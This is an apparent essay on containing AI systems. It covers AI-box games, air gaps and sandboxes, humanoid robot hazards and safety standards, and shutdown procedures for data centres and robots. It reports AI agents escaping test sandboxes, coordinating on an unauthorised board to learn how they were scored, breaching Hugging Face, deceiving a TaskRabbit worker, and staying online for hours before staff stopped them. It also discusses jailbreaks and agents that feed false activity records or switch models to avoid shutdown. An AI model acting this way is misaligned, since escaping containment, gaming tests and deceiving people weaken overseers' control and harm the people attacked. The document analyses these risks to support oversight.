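The game differs from confining a real AI in ways that help both the AI player and the gatekeeper. It helps the AI player that a single gatekeeper decides whether to release the AI and can't consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can also say "here it is", and the game treats the cure as real. Other differences help the gatekeeper. A human plays the superintelligence, has only a few hours and can't win by trickery. For example, the AI player doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

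*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* gives a good reason to doubt the role-plays. If Yudkowsky went to prison, he probably couldn't talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours, and guards in general don't seem to free prisoners who are cleverer than they are. But prisoners have more time than that, and in 2015 two murderers escaped from a New York State prison with tools smuggled in by an employee who had known them for months. The higher stakes outside a role-play can also work in the AI's favour, because a real AI might be able to cure a guard's sick child.

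Using several readers helps if all of them must agree to release the AI. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one reader, and the readers decide independently. If all three must agree, the AI's chance of release falls to 0.1%. If any one of them can release it alone, the chance rises to about 27%. Real readers aren't fully independent, because an argument that persuades one may well persuade the others. Commenters on the game have suggested adding a hidden gatekeeper who reads the transcripts but never talks to the AI, so the AI can't tailor its arguments to that person.

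Building several boxed AIs to check one another has a similar drawback. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes such a system but concedes that more boxes raise the risk of at least one escape. With ten boxes and a 1% chance of escape from each, that risk would be nearly 10% if the escapes were independent. Running the boxes also takes a lot of computing. The proposal leaves the physical boxes to other engineers, who would have to stop signals from leaking out as radio waves, sound or heat.

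### Air gaps, sandboxes and the failures of 2026

A software fault can let an AI escape a sandbox on networked hardware, but it isn't enough to let one cross an air gap. The publicly reported breakouts of 2026 involved networked machines.

The largest was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment. A combination of models reached the internet from there and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Hindustan Times.

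The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated the breach and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Nearly 700 agents took part in the attack (AFP, *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026). METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The isolation failed without anyone giving them a goal like escape or conquest.

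OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the breach, Axios reported in August. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of its competitor Anthropic, cited the breach as one reason the whole industry should slow down.

Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Anthropic had set up the tests incorrectly. Hindustan Times also mentions breaches by models from Google DeepMind and Meta, and reports that an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in its sandbox in September and reached an outside chatbot.

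In these cases, the people in charge believed their systems were isolated when they weren't. That doesn't show that a sealed machine would fail too, because a company that never connects its test machines to a network can't accidentally leave the connection open. People would still have to set up and guard an air-gapped machine, and they could plug in the wrong cable. But checking a room for cables is much easier than checking thousands of lines of software for an unexpected way out.

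Air gaps can fail when people carry things across them. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, where the control computers had no internet connection. The worm probably got in on removable drives. Outsiders sent Stuxnet in, but an AI trying to get something out would need help from someone inside, whether or not that person realised they were helping.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well AI companies contain their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores AI developers' safety policies. Scores for "containment measures", which here means security measures in general, ranged from 0% to 74%. xAI and the South Korean company Naver got zero, xAI because its policy mentioned appropriate security standards without describing them. The companies did worse at proving that their measures were good enough. Amazon scored highest,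 at 50%, for using formal methods to verify some of its measures, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got 25%. The scores are based on written policies, so a company's actual security could be better or worse than its score suggests.

### What sealing costs

An AI on a sealed machine can't look up today's news, current prices or a software flaw discovered last week unless people bring the data in. Its owners can load a lot beforehand, since the compressed text of the English Wikipedia takes up only about 25 GB. But each later delivery takes time and gives someone a chance to carry something out.

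The AI also loses most of its tools. It can still do calculations and run programs inside the sealed machine, but it can't send an email, book a flight or fix software on someone else's computer. If it needs an experimental result, people have to run the experiment and type in the answer, which may take weeks.

Getting results out of a sealed system is slow because people have to read them. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces that much in under an hour, and a rack can run many conversations at once. Sealing therefore hinders work least when the AI needs a lot of computing to find a short answer, such as whether a conjecture is true, and most when the output is long, such as a large program. It also rules out work that consists of acting on other people's computers.

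Sandboxes also have drawbacks, though smaller ones. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) notes that they can slow a system down and make it less useful. A developer can recover some usefulness by gradually loosening the sandbox, for instance by allowing access to one website. An air gap can't be loosened this way, because even one network connection eliminates it.

Confinement also limits revenue. A sealed machine can't serve customers over the internet, so its owner can sell access only to people who come to the machine or buy one of their own. Some customers want a sealed machine, such as the buyers of Google's air-gapped version, but hardly any of them want it to protect the world from the AI.

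The book companion says AI companies now connect their models to the internet by default because a model that can read a customer's email and search the web makes more money. It calls the idea that laboratories might keep advanced AI in a box "rather quaint". It concedes that companies don't give models internet access during training, but that claim is now outdated. OpenAI confirmed in September that its models had accessed US government websites during training and evaluation, according to Hindustan Times.

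The companion also argues that a company that kept its AI tightly confined would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor. This argument is about incentives and doesn't show that confinement fails. Governments could change the incentives by requiring every company to tightly confine certain models. Without such a rule, a company that confined its own AI perfectly would still leave the world exposed to other companies' AIs.

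The cost also depends on how long the AI stays confined. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that a confined superintelligence should never be released, even if people have reason to think it is benign. Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined one eventually, and that it would be better if the first were benign. He proposed that developers study an AI in isolation and then remove the barriers gradually, starting with limited communication. A company that isolated each new model for its first month would lose about a month of sales per model. It would also have to trust that a model that behaved well in confinement would continue to do so after release.

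## Which dangers does a body add, and which exist without one?

A body lets an AI injure people nearby, by colliding with, crushing or falling on them, or by mishandling ordinary things like hot water. An AI doesn't need a body to break into computers, persuade people or pay them to do things, and it can do all of this from thousands of kilometres away. A single robot with no network connection is easier to contain than an AI on the internet, mostly because it is offline.

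### Collisions, falls and fires

The energy of a moving robot is

kinetic energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 70 kg humanoid robot walking at 1.5 metres per second has 79 joules of kinetic energy, but it can release much more energy in other ways. The table assumes a robot of that weight with the same battery as Figure 03.

| Event | Energy |
|---|---|
| The robot walks into someone | 79 joules |
| It drops a 10 kg box from 1.5 metres | 147 joules |
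| It falls over, and its centre of mass drops by 90 cm | 620 joules |
| Its fully charged 2.3 kWh battery burns | At least 8.3 million joules |

How badly a collision hurts depends partly on how suddenly the robot stops, because the average force is the robot's kinetic energy divided by the stopping distance. If the robot pins someone against a wall and 5 cm of padding absorbs the impact, the force averages about 1,600 newtons. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 guideline for robots that work beside people, allows 140 newtons on the chest in a sustained squeeze and twice that in a brief impact. By this rough calculation, the robot would have to slow to about 0.6 metres per second to stay within the limit. A person standing in the open would be hit less hard because they could move backward, but they might fall.

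Even a slow-moving body can crush someone, because a motor can keep pushing after the first contact. Switching the motor off may leave the person trapped if the joint locks in place.

A battery fire releases its energy over minutes instead of all at once, and burning plastic and electrolyte add to the heat. Figure 03's battery holds about as much energy as those of four or five electric bicycles. Stationary computers have this hazard too: in September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down hundreds of public services. A household robot may carry its battery into a bedroom, though, whereas a data centre can keep its batteries in a separate room.

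Even a very reliable robot can make many mistakes if it moves often enough. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, describe a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 errors a day. Most would probably be harmless, like a dropped sock, but Rachman and colleagues point out that an error in a hospital could be deadly.

The danger also depends on the number of robots. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that companies will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. If each of those 82,000 robots made 10,000 movements a day and one movement in a million hurt somebody, they would injure 820 people every day.

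### Safe movements and safe meanings

Roboticists have mostly treated safety as a matter of movement: how fast a robot goes, how hard it pushes and how close it comes to people. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as avoiding a set of unsafe physical states. Engineers can often write such rules as formulas. For example, a robot that has to stop before it meets an approaching person needs to start reacting at a distance of

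person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + robot's speed × (reaction time + ½ braking time)

The factor of one half is there because the robot slows down steadily as it brakes. Engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second. If the robot is walking at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes in 0.5 seconds, it needs about 1.5 metres of separation from the person. If it takes a full second to react because a large model has to interpret the scene first, it needs 4.3 metres. A simple sensor wired to the brakes is therefore often better for this job than a large model.

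Formulas that limit force, speed or distance don't cover the danger of a hot bath. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident asks a robot for a "nice and toasty" bath. The robot could turn on the tap gently, with nobody in the room, and stay within every such limit. But water at 60 °C can cause serious burns in about five seconds. Running the bath safely requires knowing that somebody will get in and that old people's skin burns easily.

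Sinha and colleagues call this semantic safety. Their examples are handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, who could choke on it, and leaving a blanket on a space heater. They see no clear boundary between physical and semantic safety. Hazards vary in how much they depend on context and in how long they take to cause harm. A blanket may take an hour to catch fire, by which time the robot has left the room and stopping its motors won't help.

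Mobility also endangers privacy. A robot carries its cameras wherever it goes, including places where nobody would install a fixed camera. Sinha and colleagues mention a Roomba vacuum cleaner that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020.

### Testing whether an AI understands danger

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests from Google DeepMind for semantic safety. When asked about situations based on hospital injury reports, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini both gave the desired answer about 90% of the time.

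Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) made the tests harder in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. They drew on a US database of injury reports from around 100 hospital emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. An AI model turned reports like this into short scenarios with a possible action for a robot, such as alerting the grandmother. Other models turned scenarios into images and videos. Five people then answered the safety questions for each text scenario and video, and Jindal and colleagues discarded cases where the five disagreed too much.

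The result, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, with questions about the likely injury, its severity and what the proposed action would do.
- 287 videos of 5 to 10 seconds, with questions about whether someone could get hurt and the last moment at which a robot could prevent it.
- 164 images, each with a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". The model has to point only to objects that the robot can handle under that rule.

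The best models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the likely injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. They were worse at judging what an action would do, with a top score of 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 percentage points lower on video than on text, and Claude's was 27 points lower.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also misjudged the last moment to step in by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for a walking person to cover 1.2 metres. All the models broke the rules about the robot's body, in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues got the lowest rate by training a robot model on only 200 more examples, so the models probably broke these rules partly because they had seen little about grippers and their limits.

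Large models did better on these tests. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and faster version of GPT-5, scored 20 points lower on identifying the likely injury. A self-contained robot has to use a model that fits its onboard computer, so it may have worse judgement about danger. Giving small models more time to reason narrowed the gap, but a robot sometimes has to act too quickly for that.

The test's scenarios might be easier for Gemini because Google's models created them, although people supplied the correct answers. A model can also give the right answer and still move badly. Sinha and colleagues describe a robot that plans to pick up a bag of crisps and then crushes them.

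Google DeepMind has since added a benchmark that is closer to a working robot, ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada (2026) introduced in July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It tests whether the reasoning model that gives a robot's VLA its tasks refuses to make unsafe requests, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, notes that ASIMOV-Agentic also tests decisions to stop or continue. The review finds no test that measures a physical robot's full response time, from a hazard appearing to the robot acting on it.

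The newest results come from ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test Google DeepMind released on 10 November 2026. It contains hundreds of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around an AI's safety rules. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. These are Google's own figures, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

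At a failure rate of 0.5%, someone who tried 200 different jailbreaks would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if each had the same independent chance of working. The supervisor is one of Google's largest models and almost certainly runs in a data centre, so a robot that lost its connection would probably lose its best protection against jailbreaks.

Infobae also reports that the new robot model safely completed 33% more tasks with obstacles nearby and 43% more with people nearby. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 43% rise could mean going from 20% of tasks to 29%, or from 60% to 86%.

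In other tests, language models' safeguards have failed when the models controlled robots, as Digital Trends describes in *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. *LEASH* (2026) reports harm rates between 9% and 77% for six models, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. A separate layer of safety checks reduced those rates. The tasks differ from Google's, so the results don't contradict the 99.5% figure, but they are a good reason not to assume that the figure applies to every robot and every kind of danger.

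### From cages to shared floors

Factories have traditionally protected people from robots by keeping them apart. A fence surrounds the robot arm, and the arm stops when someone opens the gate. This physical confinement works even if the robot's program is badly wrong or can't recognize people, because an arm bolted to the floor can't reach past the fence.

A fence around a robot protects people less when they have to go inside to fix something. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Japan, entered a robot's fenced area without fully switching the robot off. Its arm pushed him into another machine and killed him.

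Since the 2000s, companies have also sold collaborative robots, or cobots, which can work without a fence because they limit their own speed and force. These limits mostly protect people from blunt impacts. A push of 10 newtons is harmless from a padded hand but can cause serious injury with a kitchen knife, so the risk from a robot that can pick up objects depends on what it is holding.

A humanoid is even harder to use safely without a fence. It can walk, so the area within its reach isn't fixed. It can also fall on someone nearby, and cutting its power may cause the fall. A factory can fence off a humanoid, but the robot then loses much of its advantage over an ordinary arm, which is that it can work in places built for people.

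Google has the AI watch for people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) says that the model stops a humanoid when someone comes close and resumes work once the area is clear. But Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company's feature for stopping near people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Safety engineering uses much stricter measures than AI benchmarks do. ISO 13849, a standard for machine controls, defines performance levels for safety functions. Industrial robots commonly have to meet level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose a model notices an approaching person 99.5% of the time and people approach ten times an hour. It would miss someone every 20 hours on average, which is 50,000 times as often as one failure per million hours. The two measures aren't quite the same, since the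 standard concerns faults in the control system and not errors of recognition. A model with that accuracy could be a useful extra precaution, but it couldn't replace a certified sensor.

### Few injury records

Most evidence about robot injuries comes from older factory machines. Larry Layne, a US government safety researcher, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, or fewer than two a year. The count leaves out injuries that people survived, and most of the deaths involved stationary robots rather than ones that moved around among people.

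Reports of accidents with AI-controlled robots are scarce, which is partly why Jindal and colleagues based ASIMOV on ordinary accidents. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. But robots can contribute to injuries without hitting anyone. If they bring goods to workers faster, the workers may strain themselves trying to keep up.

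A clean record from a small number of robots is weak evidence of safety. If n robots work for a year without seriously injuring anyone, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n injuries per robot per year, with 95% confidence. For 2,500 robots, the number of humanoids shipped in 2024, that upper limit is about one serious injury a year per 830 robots. At that rate, the 82,000 humanoids projected for 2026 would seriously injure about 98 people a year.

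This might barely show up in national statistics. The US database behind ASIMOV covers about one in fifty hospitals with an emergency department, so if all 98 people were injured in the United States, it would include only about two of them. Requiring manufacturers to report every serious accident would give a much clearer picture.

### Rules for robots without a fixed job

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2025. One part covers the robot, and the other the whole installation, including tools and fences. Perlo and colleagues describe the standard as guidance on assessing risks, reducing them with measures such as stopping functions, and certifying safe designs. ISO 13482 covers service robots in homes and workplaces.

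These standards were a poor fit for robots that fall over when they lose power, so ISO has been drafting another, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that actively keep their balance. A standard like this can set requirements for falling and stopping, but it can't list every unsafe way a humanoid might use an object.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Perlo and colleagues examined US, EU and UK laws in 2025 and found that the biggest gaps were in certification, testing and monitoring.

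General-purpose robots are hard to certify because regulators usually approve a machine for a particular job. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". That rule makes sense for a welding robot, but household humanoids are sold on their ability to do tasks that aren't defined in advance. Perlo and colleagues also think it unrealistic to expect the laboratories that now check materials and locks to judge an AI robot, and it isn't clear which regulator should take over.

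They also found few benchmarks for the safety of embodied AI and no laws that require companies to use them. The finding about benchmarks is already out of date, since *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* lists several. But passing a benchmark is not certification. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark tests an AI model's behaviour and doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A robot that is safe in a warehouse may not be safe in a nursery, even if it runs the same model.

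The rules for monitoring a robot after it goes on sale are vague. The Machinery Regulation requires that it be possible "at all times" to correct a machine so that it stays safe. Perlo and colleagues ask whether this means adjusting the machine's actions as they happen, updating its software or something else, and who would be responsible.

They also find the rules on accident data contradictory, because the Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep safety records for a year while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months. This seems a smaller problem than they suggest, since a company that keeps the records for a year complies with both.

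### Dangers that don't need a body

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a body is only one of several ways an AI can affect the world, along with software, communication networks, organisations and the people who use it. The paper makes this point in reply to a common objection to worries about AI, that a program without a body can't do much harm in the physical world.

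Sienicki and Sienicki cite two research systems from 2023 as evidence. ReAct let a language model alternate between reasoning and taking actions, and Toolformer taught a model when to use outside software. They caution that these systems show only particular kinds of tool use, not that an AI could run a power grid. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's agents carried it out without a body.

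A cyberattack can also break physical things. Stuxnet was only a computer program, but it destroyed centrifuges by changing how their motors ran. In principle, whoever controls a computer can use any machine it operates as an actuator.

An AI without a body can also act through people. If it had access to money, it could hire someone online to collect a parcel, or order from a laboratory. In a test before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, the model claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep bots out. The test showed that the model could deceive a worker, but researchers carried out some of the steps for it, so it did not show that the model could run such a scheme alone.

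Each arrangement allows some of these dangers and blocks others.

| Danger | Sealed machine | Networked data-centre AI | Remotely run robot | Self-contained robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuring someone directly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | Only if someone carries code out | Yes | Yes, if its main computer can reach other networks | Only if it has a connection or can get one |
| Persuading people | Only its readers | Anyone online | People nearby, and others if it is online | Mostly people nearby |
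| Paying people | Only through a reader | Yes, with access to money | Yes, with access to money and a network | Difficult without a connection |

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a body's gestures and physical presence could make an AI more persuasive, and Perlo and colleagues expect them to deepen people's emotional dependence on AI. But a humanoid can talk only to people in the room, while a chatbot can hold a million conversations at once, so the chatbot would reach far more people even if the humanoid were ten times as convincing.

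Sienicki and Sienicki summarise what gives an AI practical power in a formula:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c is the AI's cognitive capabilities, a its autonomy, r the resources it can use, d the authority people have delegated to it and k its coordination with other systems. The last term, η, is the surroundings, including any safeguards. The paper doesn't specify F, so the formula can't produce a number, and the paper doesn't claim that more of any one factor always means more risk. The formula has no separate term for a body. A robot would count as a resource, like a bank account or a login to a factory's control system.

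The objection is still partly right, because an AI that acts through people depends on their cooperation at every step. A bank can block a payment, a laboratory can query an order and a hired worker can go to the police. An AI without robots also needs people to run power stations and replace broken chips, which would give it a practical reason not to get rid of them. A million humanoids able to maintain power stations and build more robots would add a great deal to an AI's power, because they could remove that dependence. A single humanoid adds little compared with an internet connection.

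### Is an AI safer in a body?

A body could also make an AI safer, since people can see where a robot is. If a self-contained robot misbehaves, they can close a door or move away from it. A robot with Figure 03's five-hour battery could walk at most 27 km before it needed charging, if walking used no more power than the robot uses on average. An AI on the internet can contact computers on every continent in under a second, possibly without anyone noticing.

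For one robot without a network connection, this argument mostly holds. But a sealed machine also stays in one place, and it has no arms that could hit anyone. The robot is easier to contain than an online AI because it has no connection, so the argument supports disconnecting an AI, not giving it a body. Hands could weaken the isolation, because a robot can plug in a network cable or carry a memory stick to another computer, while a sealed machine needs a person to do that.

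People also learn little about what a robot's software is doing by looking at the robot. A humanoid looks the same before and after an attacker changes its program. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot might behave differently when people are watching, or alter its surroundings to make supervision harder.

Robots often failed to complete harmful tasks because they weren't dexterous enough, according to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*, a Czech report on the same test that Digital Trends covered. The report notes that this protection will disappear as robots improve.

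A fleet of robots that share a model is spread across many places, and a flaw in the model can make them all fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 robots has a 1% chance of a dangerous fault on a given day. If the faults are independent, about ten robots fail each day, and staff can deal with them one by one. If all the robots share the same flaw, there may be a 1% chance each day that all 1,000 fail together. The average is still ten a day, but no emergency service is ready for 1,000 failures at once. The jam of driverless taxis in San Francisco was a mild example, since the cars mostly just stopped.

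Sienicki and Sienicki point out that systems that share a model can make the same errors without any AI coordinating them. A flaw in the model could also affect robots that look nothing alike. Google's Gemini Robotics 2, for example, can control both humanoids and bench-mounted arms, and Parada presents the ease of moving skills between bodies as one of its main strengths.

The software can also be copied out of the robot. VLA-0, the slowest robot model that Xu and colleagues tested, takes up 7.5 GB. Copying it over a gigabit connection takes about a minute, the time a robot needs to walk 90 metres. A trillion-parameter model would take more than an hour to copy and needs data-centre hardware to run, while VLA-0 can run on a good gaming computer. The small models that fit inside robots are therefore the easiest to steal or copy, though they can also do less once copied. Encrypting the model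 and keeping its key in a protected chip would make copying harder, but it wouldn't help if the manufacturer had already installed the same model in 10,000 other robots.

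## Which is easier to stop, a data centre or a robot?

A data centre is easier to switch off safely than a humanoid robot, because the robot can fall on someone when it loses power. But people usually notice a misbehaving robot sooner, and its body is in only one place. In September 2026 OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop an AI agent after an alert, even though the company controlled the training run.

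Stopping a machine takes four steps. A person or a monitoring system has to notice the problem, someone has to decide to stop the machine, the command has to get through, and the machine has to reach a safe state. The times add up:

stopping time = noticing + deciding + sending the command + reaching a safe state

| Arrangement | Notice | Decide | Send the command | Reach a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
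| Sealed machine | Readers recognise a harmful answer | People on site | A switch in the room | At once, when the power goes off |
| Networked data-centre AI | Monitoring software raises an alert, or a victim complains | The company, perhaps under a court order | End the job, cut the network or cut the power | At once, unless copies are running elsewhere |
| Remotely run robot | People nearby, or staff watching its cameras | People nearby or remote staff | A button on the robot, or a command over the link | When the body is still and can't fall |
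| Self-contained robot | Mostly people nearby | People nearby, or remote staff if it has a radio | A button on the robot, or a radio signal if it is in range | When the body is still and can't fall |

Turning off a sealed machine takes seconds, but people may already have acted on its answers.

### What to cut in a data centre

Staff can end the AI's program, disconnect its network or turn off its power. Ending the program disrupts other users least, but it depends on working software. Disconnecting the network stops the AI from sending anything more out but leaves it running, so investigators can still examine the computer's memory. Turning off the power works whatever the software is doing, though it also stops everything else on that hardware.

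*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, points out that a shutdown can affect anything from one chip to a whole data centre. The people able to carry it out may not work for the AI's developer or owner. A developer might control the computing job while a cloud company controls the power, so officials need to know in advance whom to call.

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA TODAY that stopping an AI in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", according to *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. A site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide and can't move.

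An electricity company can't reliably shut down a data centre by cutting its power supply, because data centres have backup power. After a fire at a substation in Virginia in the summer of 2025, nearby data centres ran on backup power for several days, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes a power line failure near Washington after which data centres drawing 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup within about 30 seconds. To shut down a site completely, someone also has to turn off its generators and batteries, which is easy only if the operator cooperates.

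*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University report, describes six escalating responses. The first four are monitoring the AI, revoking its passwords and network access, shutting down the model, and shutting down the building. If those fail, officials could force network companies to disconnect the site, and finally cut its grid power. The report concludes that if the companies involved refused to act, US officials couldn't lawfully cut the power quickly and would probably have to go through the courts.

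In one example, a firm runs a hacking agent on rented computers in a shared data centre. The agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, while feeding the firm false records of its activity. The developer that licensed the model has no control over the hardware. The victims would probably be the first to notice, but they would have no way to shut the agent down.

### Copies and dependence

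Switching off a data centre doesn't stop an AI that is also running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so more places could run one, and those places are harder to spot. By the earlier estimate, a trillion-parameter model could run on two GPUs drawing 3.6 kW, little more than an electric kettle. Colgan and colleagues leave out agents that can move to new computers faster than officials can act, because they think switching off computers is unlikely to stop them.

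An agent may not even need a copy of its model to keep running. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA TODAY that an agent's harness, the software loop around the model, can switch to another company's model if it loses its first one. He says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code and thinks that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop the agent.

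That seems too pessimistic for most cases. A harness can't do much without a model, so AI companies could stop the agent by blocking the accounts it uses to reach the model. But they would have to find all those accounts, and several competing companies, perhaps in different countries, might have to act within hours.

Stopping an AI is also harder to justify when other people depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a sudden shutdown could disrupt businesses' work overnight. Whoever makes the decision therefore has to weigh the cost of a false alarm. A simple rule is to stop the AI if

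p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent and C is the cost of stopping. If stopping costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. But if the AI company pays the whole cost of stopping and would suffer only a tenth of the harm, it has a financial reason to wait until p reaches 10%.

This is an argument for letting someone outside the company order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would give that power to the Homeland Security secretary, while the rival AI Emergency Button Act would leave it with the companies. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should order a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. OpenAI's experience in September supports their objection, because the company had full authority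 to stop its agent and still took hours.

### OpenAI's delayed stop

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from the company's own report. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

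The incident lasted about 2 hours and 42 minutes from the first query to the stop. More than 90% of that time came after a person had acknowledged the alert. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the alert came within 15 minutes, which is a small part of the total.

The timings don't show what happened during the long delay. Staff may have spent it deciding what to do, or assumed that the automatic stop had worked. In the second case, a clear signal that the run was still going might have prevented most of the delay. Neither Stan nor TechSpot reports that the agent interfered with the stop.

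The agent was trying to identify the author of a blog post, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. That was fairly harmless, but an agent with a more harmful task could have done a lot in the same time. At 50 tokens a second, a model could write about 440,000 tokens, roughly the length of four novels, between the acknowledgement and the manual stop.

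OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it would not resume training the model involved.

OpenAI took much longer to notice some other incidents. Mediafax reports that an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June and that OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August, 54 days later. Reviewers also misread some alerts about agents that had reached outside services. When an agent failed to find the information it was searching for, they took this as a sign that it hadn't reached an outside service.

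Staff can also see a problem without understanding it. OpenAI says one of its teams observed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July breach didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

### Why cutting the power isn't enough for a humanoid

Machine-safety engineers distinguish three stop categories, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 defines for electrical equipment.

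| Stop category | What happens | A factory arm | A balancing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | Its brakes hold the joints | It falls |
| 1 | The machine makes a controlled stop, then the power goes off | It slows down, then the brakes hold it | It can kneel or sit before losing power |
| 2 | The machine makes a controlled stop and keeps its power | It holds still with its motors on | It can stand still and keep balancing |

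Synapticon's *The Robot Out of the Cage* says a category 0 stop assumes that "power off equals safe", which works for industrial robots in cages but fails for humanoids. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* agrees and adds that a humanoid's fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Synapticon sells motor controllers, so it has a commercial interest in more elaborate ways of stopping, but a humanoid clearly can't keep its balance without power to its motors.

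If a robot's legs go limp, its centre of mass can drop 90 cm in as little as 0.43 seconds, the free-fall time for that distance. A 70 kg robot releases about 620 joules in such a fall, as calculated earlier. It can also topple sideways and hit someone standing nearly its own height away.

A category 2 stop keeps the robot on its feet by leaving its motors powered. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, accepts only categories 0 and 1, because a fault could restart a motor that still has power. An emergency stop for a humanoid therefore has to get the robot into a stable position before cutting the power.

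### Kneeling, pausing and missed signals

Kneeling removes much of the energy from a possible fall. If a 70 kg robot lowers its centre of mass by 45 cm before the power goes off, it has only another 45 cm to fall, which would release about 310 joules. But kneeling may take a second or two, and the robot needs working legs and balance software to do it. If the balance software has failed, the operator may have to choose between letting the robot fall and letting it keep moving.

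According to Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures*, the stop button on the company's legged robot RBQ puts every joint into "High Damping", in which the joint resists outside forces but no longer accepts commands. The legs can then fold slowly under the robot's weight instead of giving way suddenly. This suits a robot with four legs and a low body, but a tall humanoid could still topple.

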